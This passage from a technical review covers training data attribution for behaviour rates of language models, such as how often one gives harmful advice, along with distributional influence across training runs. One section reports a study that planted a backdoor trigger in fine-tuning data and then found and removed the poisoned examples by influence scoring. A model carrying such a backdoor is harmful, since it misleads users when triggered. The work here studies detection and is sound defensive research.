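If a behavior occurs in one answer in 1,000 and an auditor samples ten answers to each of 44 prompts, the probability that none of the 440 answers shows the behavior is $0.999^{440}$, or about 64%. In that case, all the labels are 0, so every mean and every weight is also 0. The estimated gradient is then zero, so every training example gets an influence of zero, including any that caused the behavior.

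In another 28% of cases, the sample contains exactly one flagged answer. Its weight is +0.9, the other nine answers to that prompt get −0.1 each, and the remaining 43 prompts contribute nothing, so the auditor ends up explaining one output instead of a rate. The auditor would need to sample 20,000 answers to expect even 20 flagged ones.

The weights are also zero on a prompt where the model always misbehaves, because all the labels are 1. More samples wouldn't help, since the true gradient of a rate is zero at 100%. Removing data could still lower the rate a lot, but a method that measures only infinitesimal changes can't detect that.

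One remedy is to replace the binary label with the judge's graded score. Scores usually differ a little between answers even when none crosses the threshold, so the gradient is almost never exactly zero. But this changes the query from the rate to the average score, and the data that makes ordinary answers slightly worse may differ from the data that causes the rare terrible one.

Another option is to sample from a different model $\beta$ that misbehaves more often, and multiply each answer's contribution by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\beta(y\mid x)$ to correct for the difference. This gives the same gradient in principle, but the ratio is a product over all the tokens in an answer, so for long answers a few samples can get nearly all the weight. A third option is to use a query that needs no flagged answers, such as a direction in the model's internal activations.

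### Robots and their demonstrations

Some of the clearest evidence that this calculation is useful comes from robotics. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) derives the same decomposition for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Such a robot trains on individual movements, but its developers care about whether it completes a task, so the training loss doesn't directly measure the goal, much as it doesn't for an auditor who uses a judge. A trial run gets a return of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. A demonstration's influence on the expected return is the average, over trial runs, of the return times the demonstration's summed influence on the actions in that run. The expected return is twice the success rate minus one, so the gradients of the two rank demonstrations in the same order.

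Agia and colleagues used the scores to decide which demonstrations to drop or add, and then retrained. They tested three simulated tasks, with 300 demonstrations per task and 100 trial runs to compute the scores. A competing method selected demonstrations that people had rated higher, yet policies (models that choose a robot's actions) trained on the influence-selected data did as well or better. On the hardest task, which needs two arms, a variant that also used a measure of demonstration quality produced a policy that beat the published one with less than a third of the demonstrations. On another task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, and a good ranking helps only if the data contains something worth removing.

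They also trained a real robot arm to take a book off a shelf. When another book lay on top, the robot had to pull the target vertically so that the upper book didn't fall. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the simpler horizontal pull, so the robot learned to pull horizontally whenever it saw white. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, and in 84% after the researchers filtered the data by influence and retrained it. A rival method, which compared the situations in successful and failed runs, wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book. Trying to explain a model's harmful answers by what they have in common could lead to the same mistake.

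A third experiment is harder to interpret. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and it had learned from 80 demonstrations of sliding the bin and 40 of picking it up. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked reliably, and the robot failed every trial. Every run had a weight of −1 in the calculation because they did not center the weights, which would have made them all zero. Demonstrations therefore scored badly if they supported what the robot had done. Retraining on the selected data raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. In theory this shouldn't work, because the success rate of a policy that never succeeds has zero gradient, and the uncentered scores should average out to zero over enough runs. Presumably the signal came from the approximations in the calculation, and it was helpful because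 all the failures had the same cause.

In simulation, the rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. Agia and colleagues point out that ranking good demonstrations above bad ones takes fewer runs than estimating their influence precisely. This is encouraging for a behavior as common as harmful advice at a 45% rate, but much less so for a rare one, because 100 answers might not include any cases of it.

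### Choosing data for language models

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, used the policy gradient to select fine-tuning data. Earlier methods looked for examples that lower the loss on reference answers, but Wang and colleagues note that this loss may not correlate strongly with performance on real tasks, such as writing code that works. Their method, NICE, samples the model's own answers, scores them with the metric of interest, and looks for training examples whose gradients align with the resulting policy gradient. It needs no reference answers if the metric can be computed without them, as it can when a judge scores answers for harmful advice.

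NICE selected better data than the loss-based methods Wang and colleagues compared it with, and models trained on its subsets often outperformed models trained on the full dataset. These results support using the metric as the query, but they don't show whether individual scores are accurate, because a method can select good data if its highest and lowest scores are roughly right.

The open-source framework DataFlex includes an implementation, documented in its *NICE Data Selector* (2025). The implementation samples four answers per validation prompt, scores them with a reward model, compresses the gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and ranks training examples by their average similarity to the validation prompts. It doesn't use an inverse Hessian. Four answers may be enough when a reward model gives graded scores, but with binary labels and a behavior that occurs 10% of the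 time, about two thirds of prompts would have no flagged answer.

*ROSE* (2025) uses a loss on preference pairs as its query. The loss compares the probabilities of a better and a worse answer, so it has an ordinary gradient and requires no sampling. Models trained on the 5% of the data it selected were competitive with those trained on all of it. An auditor could build pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. The query would measure the model's preference between those particular answers, which might change even if the model gave harmful advice just as often.

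#### When the training is itself reinforcement learning

If the model learns by reinforcement learning, both sides of the influence calculation use policy gradients. The training data consists of prompts, and the gradient for each prompt also comes from sampled and scored answers. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured a math problem's influence by how well its policy gradient aligned with that of a set of validation problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the pool held 47,000 problems.

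For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling the answers for one training step took about 320 seconds, compared with 36 for the gradient computation and update. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled answers once, from the starting model, and reweighted them to estimate gradients for later versions. They give no theoretical analysis of the error this introduces. Problems that the starting model always or never solved had zero gradients, as in the rare-behavior example, and so dropped out of the calculation.

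They rescored the pool at intervals and trained each time on the top 10%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a given accuracy in 2.66 times fewer steps than with all the data, or about 2.2 times faster in wall-clock time, including scoring. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the benchmarks that supplied the validation problems was only slightly higher, at 70.3% against 69.4%. Choosing the problems at random at each interval did clearly worse, and choosing them by influence only once, at the start, gave 68.7%. The influence of a training problem apparently changes as the model learns, so scores from one checkpoint may be a poor guide to its effect at another.

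Two technical details of this study matter for attributing a rate. First, following common practice in reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues divided each centered reward by the standard deviation for its prompt. This multiplies the centered rewards by about 10 for a prompt with a rate of 1% and by 2 for one with a rate of 50%. That may be good for training, but it gives the 1% prompt five times as much weight, relative to the 50% prompt, as the rate itself would. Second, compression can ruin the ranking. When they projected full gradients to a smaller size, only about 13% of each gradient's closest matches were still the closest, hardly better than chance. Keeping a random tenth of the coordinates before projecting raised this to nearly 80%, perhaps because it filtered out numerical noise.

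*GradAlign* (2026) uses a similar score and samples more answers for each validation problem than for each training problem, because errors in the validation gradient affect every comparison. It leaves out the Hessian on the grounds that each problem takes part in only a few updates. That argument applies better to choosing what to train on next than to tracing a finished model's behavior back to its training data.

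### Behavior, intervention and process

Using the rate as the query settles only one of the three choices that define an influence, namely the behavior. The common methods also differ in the intervention and the training process, as Li and colleagues lay out:

| Method | Behavior | Intervention on $z$ | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Extra weight | One more training step |
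| Trajectory methods | Loss on the query | Extra weight | Effects added up over saved checkpoints |
| Influence function | Loss on the query | Tiny extra weight | Settling into a new nearby optimum |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Removal | Retraining |

The score-function gradient changes only the behavior column, not the other two. NICE, for example, measures the right behavior but estimates the effect of one more training step. An auditor who wants to know the effect of removing data and retraining still has to account for that difference.

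Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons why methods disagree. Either the methods estimate different quantities (specification mismatch), or they estimate the same quantity and at least one does it badly (approximation error). The researchers can tell the two apart in their logistic regression on clothing pictures.

Of the four behaviors compared, the loss and a "soft margin" ranked the training examples identically, because each is a monotonic function of the other. The correct class's raw score (its logit) and that score minus the highest other score (the hard margin) gave clearly different rankings. Removing examples also gave a different ranking from giving them extra weight, and the difference depended on how much weight was added. Five training steps gave nearly the same ranking as one, but the inverse Hessian did not.

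With all three choices fixed, the approximations were good for small changes and got worse for larger ones. The exception was the logit after a single update, where a linear formula is exact because the logit in this model is a linear function of the parameters. A small image network showed the same overall pattern. A rate over sampled answers is far from linear, and this nonlinearity may be as much of a problem as the choice of query for an auditor who removes large chunks of data.

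#### Does the right query help in practice?

The next experiments kept the data and the estimation method fixed and changed the query. In one, Li and colleagues gave a fifth of 45,000 training images wrong labels and tried to find the mislabeled images by their effect on a clean set. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and here about 0.2 for a random one. For TracIn, a trajectory method, switching from the loss to the logit of the correct class raised the area from 0.35 to 0.60. For the iterative inverse-Hessian method that Koh and Liang used, the same switch lowered it from 0.54 to 0.42, and that method did best with the hard margin, at 0.59. Retraining without the 10% of images that TracIn ranked most harmful improved accuracy by 3.2 points when the ranking used the logit and 1.1 points when it used the loss. So the loss can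 be a bad default, but no single replacement suits every method.

For language models, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that belonged to a different question. Queries about the answer choice found the wrong answers well, with areas between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. With gradient similarity, the explanation loss was better than the answer margin at finding the mismatched explanations, scoring 0.60 against 0.24. The loss averaged over a whole response was also poor at finding wrong answers, because the few fragments that carry the answer contribute little to the average. It would be poor at finding a harmful sentence in an otherwise ordinary page of advice for the same reason.

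The last test comes closest to attributing a propensity. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model choose a particular wrong answer only in certain contexts. Other training examples paired the same trigger with correct answers in harmless contexts. The fine-tuned model chose the planted wrong answer on 80.9% of the relevant prompts, which is a rate of behavior over a set of prompts.

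TracIn found the poisoned examples with an area of 0.87 when the query was the logit of the answer, and 0.48 when it was the loss on the whole response. A random ranking scored about 0.1. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by the logit query cut the attack's success rate to about 5% and barely changed accuracy on clean questions. Similarity between the model's internal representations, which ignores the behavior, picked out harmless examples with the trigger twice as often as chance. The method mattered as well as the query, since gradient similarity and two other methods scored 0.22 or lower with every query, including the ones that worked for TracIn.

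In this test, a single answer token showed whether the backdoor had worked. The probability of that token is the rate on the prompt, so its gradient can be computed without sampling. Harmful advice would need a query built from sampled and judged answers, because no single token determines whether the advice is harmful. Li and colleagues did not test such a query. It would match the behavior as closely as the logit did here, but would add sampling noise and the judge's errors. Its gradient applies directly to the models trained on bad advice, and retraining without the examples it ranks highest would show whether the close match outweighs the noise.

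## What can the spread over training runs show that the average hides?

Suppose a model trained on all of an auditor's data gives harmful advice 20% of the time, whatever the seed. When the auditor removes a subset $S$ and retrains, half of the training runs produce a model that never gives harmful advice, and the other half produce one that gives it 40% of the time. The mean rate is 20% with or without $S$, so $A(S)$ is zero. But an auditor who retrains only once will conclude either that $S$ caused all of the harmful advice or that $S$ was reducing it.

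Whether the split matters depends on what the developer does with the model. If the developer releases one model untested, and harm is proportional to the number of harmful answers, the expected harm is the same for both datasets and the mean is enough. If the developer refuses to release a model with a rate above 30%, models trained on the full dataset always pass, while those trained on the reduced one fail half the time. A developer who can train and test four models might prefer the reduced dataset, because there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of them never gives harmful advice.

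### Real and apparent differences between runs

Some behaviors of language models do vary this much. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with different seeds, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Before this training, the model admitted 67.7% of its failures. Afterward, the mean over the 20 runs was slightly lower, at 62.8%, but individual runs ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, with ten above the starting model and ten below. The share of puzzles solved varied less, from 34.0% to 49.0%.

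The training data can control this spread. In another experiment, some training examples contained the phrase "Thanks for the question", but nothing in the prompt indicated when the model should use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. Feng and colleagues then ended each prompt with one of two markers and trained the model to use the phrase after one marker and omit it after the other. At the end of training, 19 of 20 runs followed this rule perfectly.

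Training data can also split runs into two groups. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), none of 20 runs on a clean corpus diverged (the loss rose sharply and stayed high), at any model size. With noise mixed into the corpus, some runs diverged and others didn't, although they differed only in their seeds. More noise made divergence more common. A developer would notice a diverged run immediately, but wouldn't immediately notice that a model had become more willing to give harmful advice.

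Some of the spread that an evaluator measures is noise from using a limited test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times, and the best run was 1.4 points more accurate than the worst. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. The models were about equally good, and most of the variation was this kind of noise.

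Sampling noise also makes measured propensities vary between runs. If every model has a true rate of 20% and the auditor measures each on 100 answers, the measured rates will still have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The auditor can subtract this sampling variance, or split the prompts in half and check whether the runs with high rates on one half also have high rates on the other. Jordan found real differences between runs when fine-tuning was unstable and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Emergent misalignment looks like the second case, since the model learns from career advice and the evaluator asks about burning oil.

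### Distributional influence

To state the definition that Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose, let $X$ be the rate of a model from a random training run on $D$, and let $Y$ be the rate of a model from a random run on $D\setminus S$. The definition also works for any other measurement on a trained model, such as its loss on a test example. The distributional influence of $S$ is

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(S)=\Delta\big(\mathrm{dist}(X)\,\|\,\mathrm{dist}(Y)\big),$$

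where $\Delta$ can be any measure of the difference between two distributions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use three:

- mean influence, $\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$
- variance influence, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$
- Wasserstein influence, $W_2(X,Y)$

Mean influence on the rate is exactly $A(S)$, so the ordinary definition is a special case of this one. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability mass. With $n$ runs on each dataset, the auditor can compute it by sorting both lists of rates, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps:

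$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big)^2}$$

In the opening example, every run moves from 20% to either 0% or 40%, so the distance is 20 points. The table compares this with other possible effects of removing $S$, assuming every run on the full data has a rate of 20%.

| Rates without $S$ | Mean influence | Variance influence (squared points) | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|
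| 20% in every run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% in half the runs, 40% in the rest | 0 | 400 | 20 points |
| 0% in every run | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| 40% in every run | −20 points | 0 | 20 points |

The Wasserstein distance is the same whether removing $S$ eliminates the harmful advice, doubles it, or makes its rate vary by chance from run to run, so the auditor has to look at the mean or the runs themselves to tell which happened. Two finite sets of runs on identical data will also be some distance apart, and the auditor needs to know how far before treating a distance as evidence. Pooling the answers from all runs and comparing their texts might not reveal the split between runs, because one answer in five is harmful with or without $S$.

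*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much removing it raises the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. Like variance influence, this score credits data that settles how the model answers. Like a distance, it doesn't show which answer the data favors, since entropy is low whether the model is certain to give harmful advice or certain not to.

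An auditor usually has one released model to explain and may not care about the models that other seeds would have produced. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a line of research that takes this view and attributes the model from a single training run, without averaging over runs. That seems right for explaining a finished model, but it doesn't tell a developer what to expect from the next training run. The method that Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose can serve both purposes because it produces an estimate for each run along the way.

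### Shifting each trained model

The method avoids retraining on the reduced data. It has three steps:

1. Train several models on the full data with different seeds, and measure each one's rate.
2. For each model, estimate how its weights would have differed if the same run had not included $S$, and convert this into a change in its rate.
3. Compare the measured rates with the shifted rates, using the chosen $\Delta$.

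Suppose four models have rates of 10%, 15%, 25% and 30%, and the estimated changes are −10, −5, +5 and +10 points. The rates become 0%, 10%, 30% and 40%. The mean is still 20%, but the variance rises from 62.5 to 250 squared points, and the Wasserstein distance is about 8 points. If every model had shifted by the same amount, the variance wouldn't have changed, so the spread changes only when the same data affects different runs differently. An auditor who computes influence on a single model can't see that difference.

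For step 2, Mlodozeniec and colleagues start with unrolled differentiation, which, like MAGIC, follows the effect of an example through every step of training. In stochastic gradient descent, each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of $B$ examples and moves the weights against it, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta_t$. Let $d_t$ be the estimated displacement of the weights after $t$ steps if the run had left out example $z$. It starts at zero and then follows

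$$d_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,d_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\,\mathbb{1}[z\text{ is in the batch}],$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. Whenever $z$ comes up, leaving it out would have spared the weights one push, and the last term adds that push back. The factor in front of $d_t$ describes what the other examples do about the displacement. In directions where their loss curves upward they pull the weights back, and in flat directions the displacement persists.

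After a run of $T$ steps, the shifted rate is $p(\theta_T)+\nabla p(\theta_T)^\top d_T$. Here $\nabla p$ is the gradient computed from sampled and judged answers, so each shift is an ordinary influence on a rate for one model. Collecting these estimates over many runs gives the distributional influence.

The calculation requires no stored checkpoints or Hessians, and its compute grows only in proportion to the length of training. However, it has to track a separate displacement vector, with one entry per trained weight, for every example or group that the auditor might remove. For the 5,900 examples of bad career advice, that means updating 5,900 vectors at every step.

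### Replacing the training history with a formula

An influence function is much cheaper because it uses only the finished model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation converges to it if training goes on long enough. The reason is fairly simple. Near a minimum $\theta^*$, the batch Hessians average out to the Hessian $H$ of the full loss, and since $z$ appears in a fraction $B/N$ of the batches, the pushes average out to $\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta^*)/N$. The displacement stops changing when the pull $Hd$ balances the push:

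$$Hd=\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{1}{N}H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)+d_{\text{flat}}$$

Here $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in directions with curvature and maps the flat ones to zero. The extra term $d_{\text{flat}}$ lies entirely in the flat directions, depends on the history of the run, and may never converge. Apart from that term, the expression is the influence function's prediction for removing $z$.

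Unlike the usual derivation, this theorem allows each run to end at a different minimum. It does require that:

- the learning rate shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that training can still reach a minimum ($\sum\eta_t=\infty$ and $\sum\eta_t^2<\infty$)
- the weights approach a local minimum and not a saddle point, where the displacement would grow without limit
- the gradient of $z$ has no component in the flat directions
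- nonzero curvatures at the minima stay above some fixed positive value
- noiseless gradient descent from nearby points converges to the minima quickly enough

The theorem also relies on standard assumptions about smoothness and boundedness. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the assumption about the speed of convergence the most substantive. For fine-tuning, the bigger problem is probably that the theorem describes the limit of endless training, whereas developers often make a single pass over the data. In an experiment on a small network, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and it was higher with small learning rates. The flat directions made almost no difference to the predictions.

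#### Moving one distribution onto another

A second theorem drops the training history altogether and treats the final weights as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution, in which settings with lower loss are exponentially more likely:

$$p_\epsilon(\theta)\propto\exp\!\big(-\beta\,[L_D(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)]\big)$$

$L_D$ is the average loss on the full data. The example $z$ has its normal weight when $\epsilon=0$ and is absent when $\epsilon=1/N$. As the inverse temperature $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the settings with the lowest loss. This distribution is a reasonable choice because stochastic gradient descent resembles Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step and eventually produces weights distributed this way.

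Now take models from the distribution for the full data and move each by a small step $\epsilon\,r(\theta)$. The aim is to choose $r$ so that the moved models match the distribution with $z$ downweighted as closely as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, and for small enough $\epsilon$, no choice beats the influence function, $r(\theta)=H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta)$ at the minima. They divide the divergence by $\beta$ to keep it finite. The part that depends on $r$ is then, to leading order,

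$$\epsilon^2\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,r^\top H r-r^\top\nabla L(z,\theta)\Big],$$

which is smallest where $Hr=\nabla L(z,\theta)$.

The theorem assumes that the loss on $z$ is the same at every global minimum. Without this assumption, downweighting $z$ would break the tie between minima, and in the limit all the probability would move to the ones that fit $z$ worst. A small step can't move a model from one minimum to a distant one. So if removing $S$ sends training runs to different kinds of solution, as it might in the example with rates of 0% and 40%, shifting each existing model slightly could completely miss the kind of split that is one of the main reasons to look beyond the mean.

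### Tests on small networks

The first demonstration in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* is a one-input regression on synthetic data. Removing the training point $x_{30}$ changed the mean prediction at a chosen test input the most, but $x_{31}$ had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing $x_{31}$ moved the mean only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

The next test used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight inputs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a subset of the data, retrained the models, and compared the results with the predictions of unrolled differentiation. The predicted distribution was closer to that of the retrained models than the original models' distribution was, both in its mean and in Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find training examples whose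 removal was predicted to make a measurement vary less between runs while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

They also checked whether the choice of $\Delta$ affects which data looks important. For each dataset, they drew 20 random subsets, each leaving out 10% of the examples, and trained 50 models on each subset. On average, the top tenths by mean influence and by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% for concrete and 54% for MNIST. For mean and variance influence, the overlap was 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. These rankings come from real retraining, so approximation error can't explain the disagreement. Sampling noise might explain some of it, since a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%.

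#### Scoring predictions of spread

The ordinary linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests only a method's predictions of mean influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues generalize it to a distributional LDS, which works with any choice of $\Delta$. They recommend the Wasserstein version for benchmarks.

On this test, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance adequately. Influence functions weren't accurate enough, even with an exact Hessian. This is consistent with the MNIST result, because finding a few examples with extreme effects on the variance is easier than ranking random subsets that all have similar effects. For now, an auditor who wants to know about spread can't rely on influence functions, even though they take less compute.

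The distributional scores also exposed an error that the ordinary LDS can't detect. EK-FAC often predicts changes in roughly the right order but wrong in size by a large factor. A rank correlation of means is the same if every prediction is ten times too large. The variance isn't so forgiving. If a method multiplies every shift $s$ by a factor $c$, the predicted change in variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+cs)-\mathrm{Var}(X)=2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,s)+c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s),$$

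and a large $c$ inflates the second term more than the first, which can change the order of the subsets. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale by applying the true Hessian to some training gradients, applying the approximate inverse to the result, and finding the factor that best recovers the original gradients. This requires no retraining. It improved the scores only slightly, but without it the distributions predicted with EK-FAC didn't look reasonable.

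#### Leave-one-out retraining

Earlier researchers found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing a single example and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so the difference between any two models comes almost entirely from randomness in training. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between predictions and individual retrained models was close to zero. Averaging over seeds raised the correlation, which approached 90% with hundreds of seeds per example.

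*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites the same sensitivity to randomness as a reason to question leave-one-out as a goal. The two positions are compatible, because the influence function can correctly estimate the average effect of one example even when that effect is too small for an auditor to care about.

Noise also makes methods look worse than they are when researchers remove larger subsets. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that if $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and each subset gets $R$ training runs, then

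$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The median $\lambda$ was 3.43 for an image classifier, ResNet-9, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With one run per subset, a perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 on the classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. Vary and colleagues estimate the variance between seeds and correct for it, which takes far fewer runs than removing it by averaging. They compute the variance for each subset and average these variances into a single number. An auditor interested in spread would want to keep the variances separate, because variance influence is supposed to find subsets with unusually large variance.

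### Language models

All the distributional tests used very small networks. The network for the concrete data has about 34,000 parameters and the one for MNIST about 570,000, while the models trained on bad career advice have 7 billion. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that influence functions could extend the approach to language models, but no later study seems to have predicted how removing data changes the spread of a language model's behavior over training runs.

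Researchers who work on language models mostly mention the problem without pursuing it. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that attribution methods can confuse the effect of an example with training noise, calls averaging over many runs "prohibitively expensive", and proposes a different model architecture instead. Vary and colleagues retrained language models many times, but they measured the mean over runs and did not attribute propensities.

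Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did study a propensity, how often a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. They kept the order of the training data fixed, so reshuffling couldn't cause the differences they saw. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the result holds for only one order, and the effect may differ in another.

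Even fixing the seed may not hold the rest of the run constant. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces. Mathematically this makes no difference, but it changes the rounding errors. Across six such configurations, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own samples and small differences can compound. Ordinary fine-tuning is probably less sensitive.

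How well an attribution score works can also depend on which answers happen to be sampled. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, a score based on gradient direction separated the responsible answers from the others at 0.624 for one training seed, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers repeated the calculation with new answers from the same checkpoint, they got 0.526, which they couldn't distinguish from chance.

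### Bayesian influence functions

The closest thing to a distributional method at the scale of language models is the Bayesian influence function, from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. It replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over weights, and defines influence as the change in the average of a query when an example gets slightly more weight. The distribution is a Bayesian posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data better. Let example $i$ have weight $w_i$ and loss $\ell_i(\theta)$, so that the probability of $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i w_i\ell_i(\theta))$ times a prior. Differentiating the average of a query $f$ then gives

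$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f(\theta)]}{\partial w_i}=-\big(\mathbb{E}[f\ell_i]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\big)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),f(\theta)\big).$$

One can estimate the influence without a Hessian by drawing many sets of weights and checking whether the query $f$ rises and falls with the loss on example $i$. If $f$ is the rate of harmful advice, and versions of the model that fit example $i$ better also give more harmful advice, the covariance is negative and the influence is positive.

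Sampling from the full posterior of a neural network is intractable, so Kreer and colleagues sample with Langevin dynamics and add a penalty, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$, that keeps the samples near the trained weights $\theta^*$. If the loss were quadratic and the query linear in the weights, the result would be $-\nabla f^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. This is the damped influence function, in which the small constant $\gamma$ makes the Hessian $H$ invertible. Real losses aren't quadratic, and the covariance also captures some effects that the classical formula leaves out.

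Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a version of distributional attribution that measures the shift in the mean. But all of its samples surround a single trained model, so the distribution is not the one over training runs. If half the runs end at 0% and the other half at 40%, samples around a 0% model will give no information about the 40% models. The same samples could be used to estimate influence on the variance, which is $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2)$, but this would also be the variance around one model.

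The method is useful to an auditor because it doesn't need the query's gradient. The judge's labels can go directly into the covariance, and random sampling errors in the measured rate add noise but no bias. But every draw needs its own set of answers. With 2,000 draws and ten answers to each of 44 prompts, the judge would have to read 880,000 answers. Kreer and colleagues used losses as their queries, which take much less compute.

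Researchers tested the Bayesian influence function on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. It predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new seeds, both methods' scores changed substantially, but the methods still agreed with each other. The researchers suggest that either the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the real effect of individual examples. Noise in the retrained models could also be responsible, since the researchers trained only one model per subset.

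The results for language models are weaker. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Even after a wide search for good sampling settings, the Bayesian influence function had an LDS of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient similarity. They attribute the lower score to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap.

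The method also runs on larger models. On Pythia-2.8B, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, which has to fit its approximation of the Hessian before computing any scores. Checking accuracy would have required retraining, which takes too much compute at that size, so the comparison measured only speed. In slides for a conference talk on the method, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list its limits as about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and call the choice of sampling settings an open question.

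## Which distances between output distributions can be estimated from samples?

An auditor who retrains a model without a subset $S$ has two sets of answers to compare. The auditor can compare the judge's binary labels, the judge's graded scores, or the texts themselves, either as plain strings or as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A few hundred answers are often enough to detect a change in labels or scores. Distances between texts use more of the information in the answers, but most are harder to estimate, and a large distance may be unrelated to the behavior.

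Let $\mu$ be the distribution of one model's labels, scores or texts, and $\nu$ the other model's. The usual distances are:

- **Wasserstein distance:** $W_p(\mu,\nu)=\min_\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\lVert u-v\rVert^p\big)^{1/p}$, where $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the mass of $\mu$ to where $\nu$ has it. With $p=1$, this is the average distance that the mass travels under the best plan.
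- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** of $\nu$ from $\mu$: $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_u\nu(u)\ln\frac{\nu(u)}{\mu(u)}$.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):** $\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v)$, where $u,u'$ come from $\mu$, $v,v'$ come from $\nu$, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two items are. The MMD is large if each model's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the other model's.

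### Binary labels

Suppose the rate of harmful advice rises from 2% to 6%. Turning the old distribution of labels into the new one means moving 4% of the mass from 0 to 1, so $W_1=0.04$, which is just the rate difference. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is

$$0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.02}+0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.98}\approx0.066-0.039=0.027\text{ nats},$$

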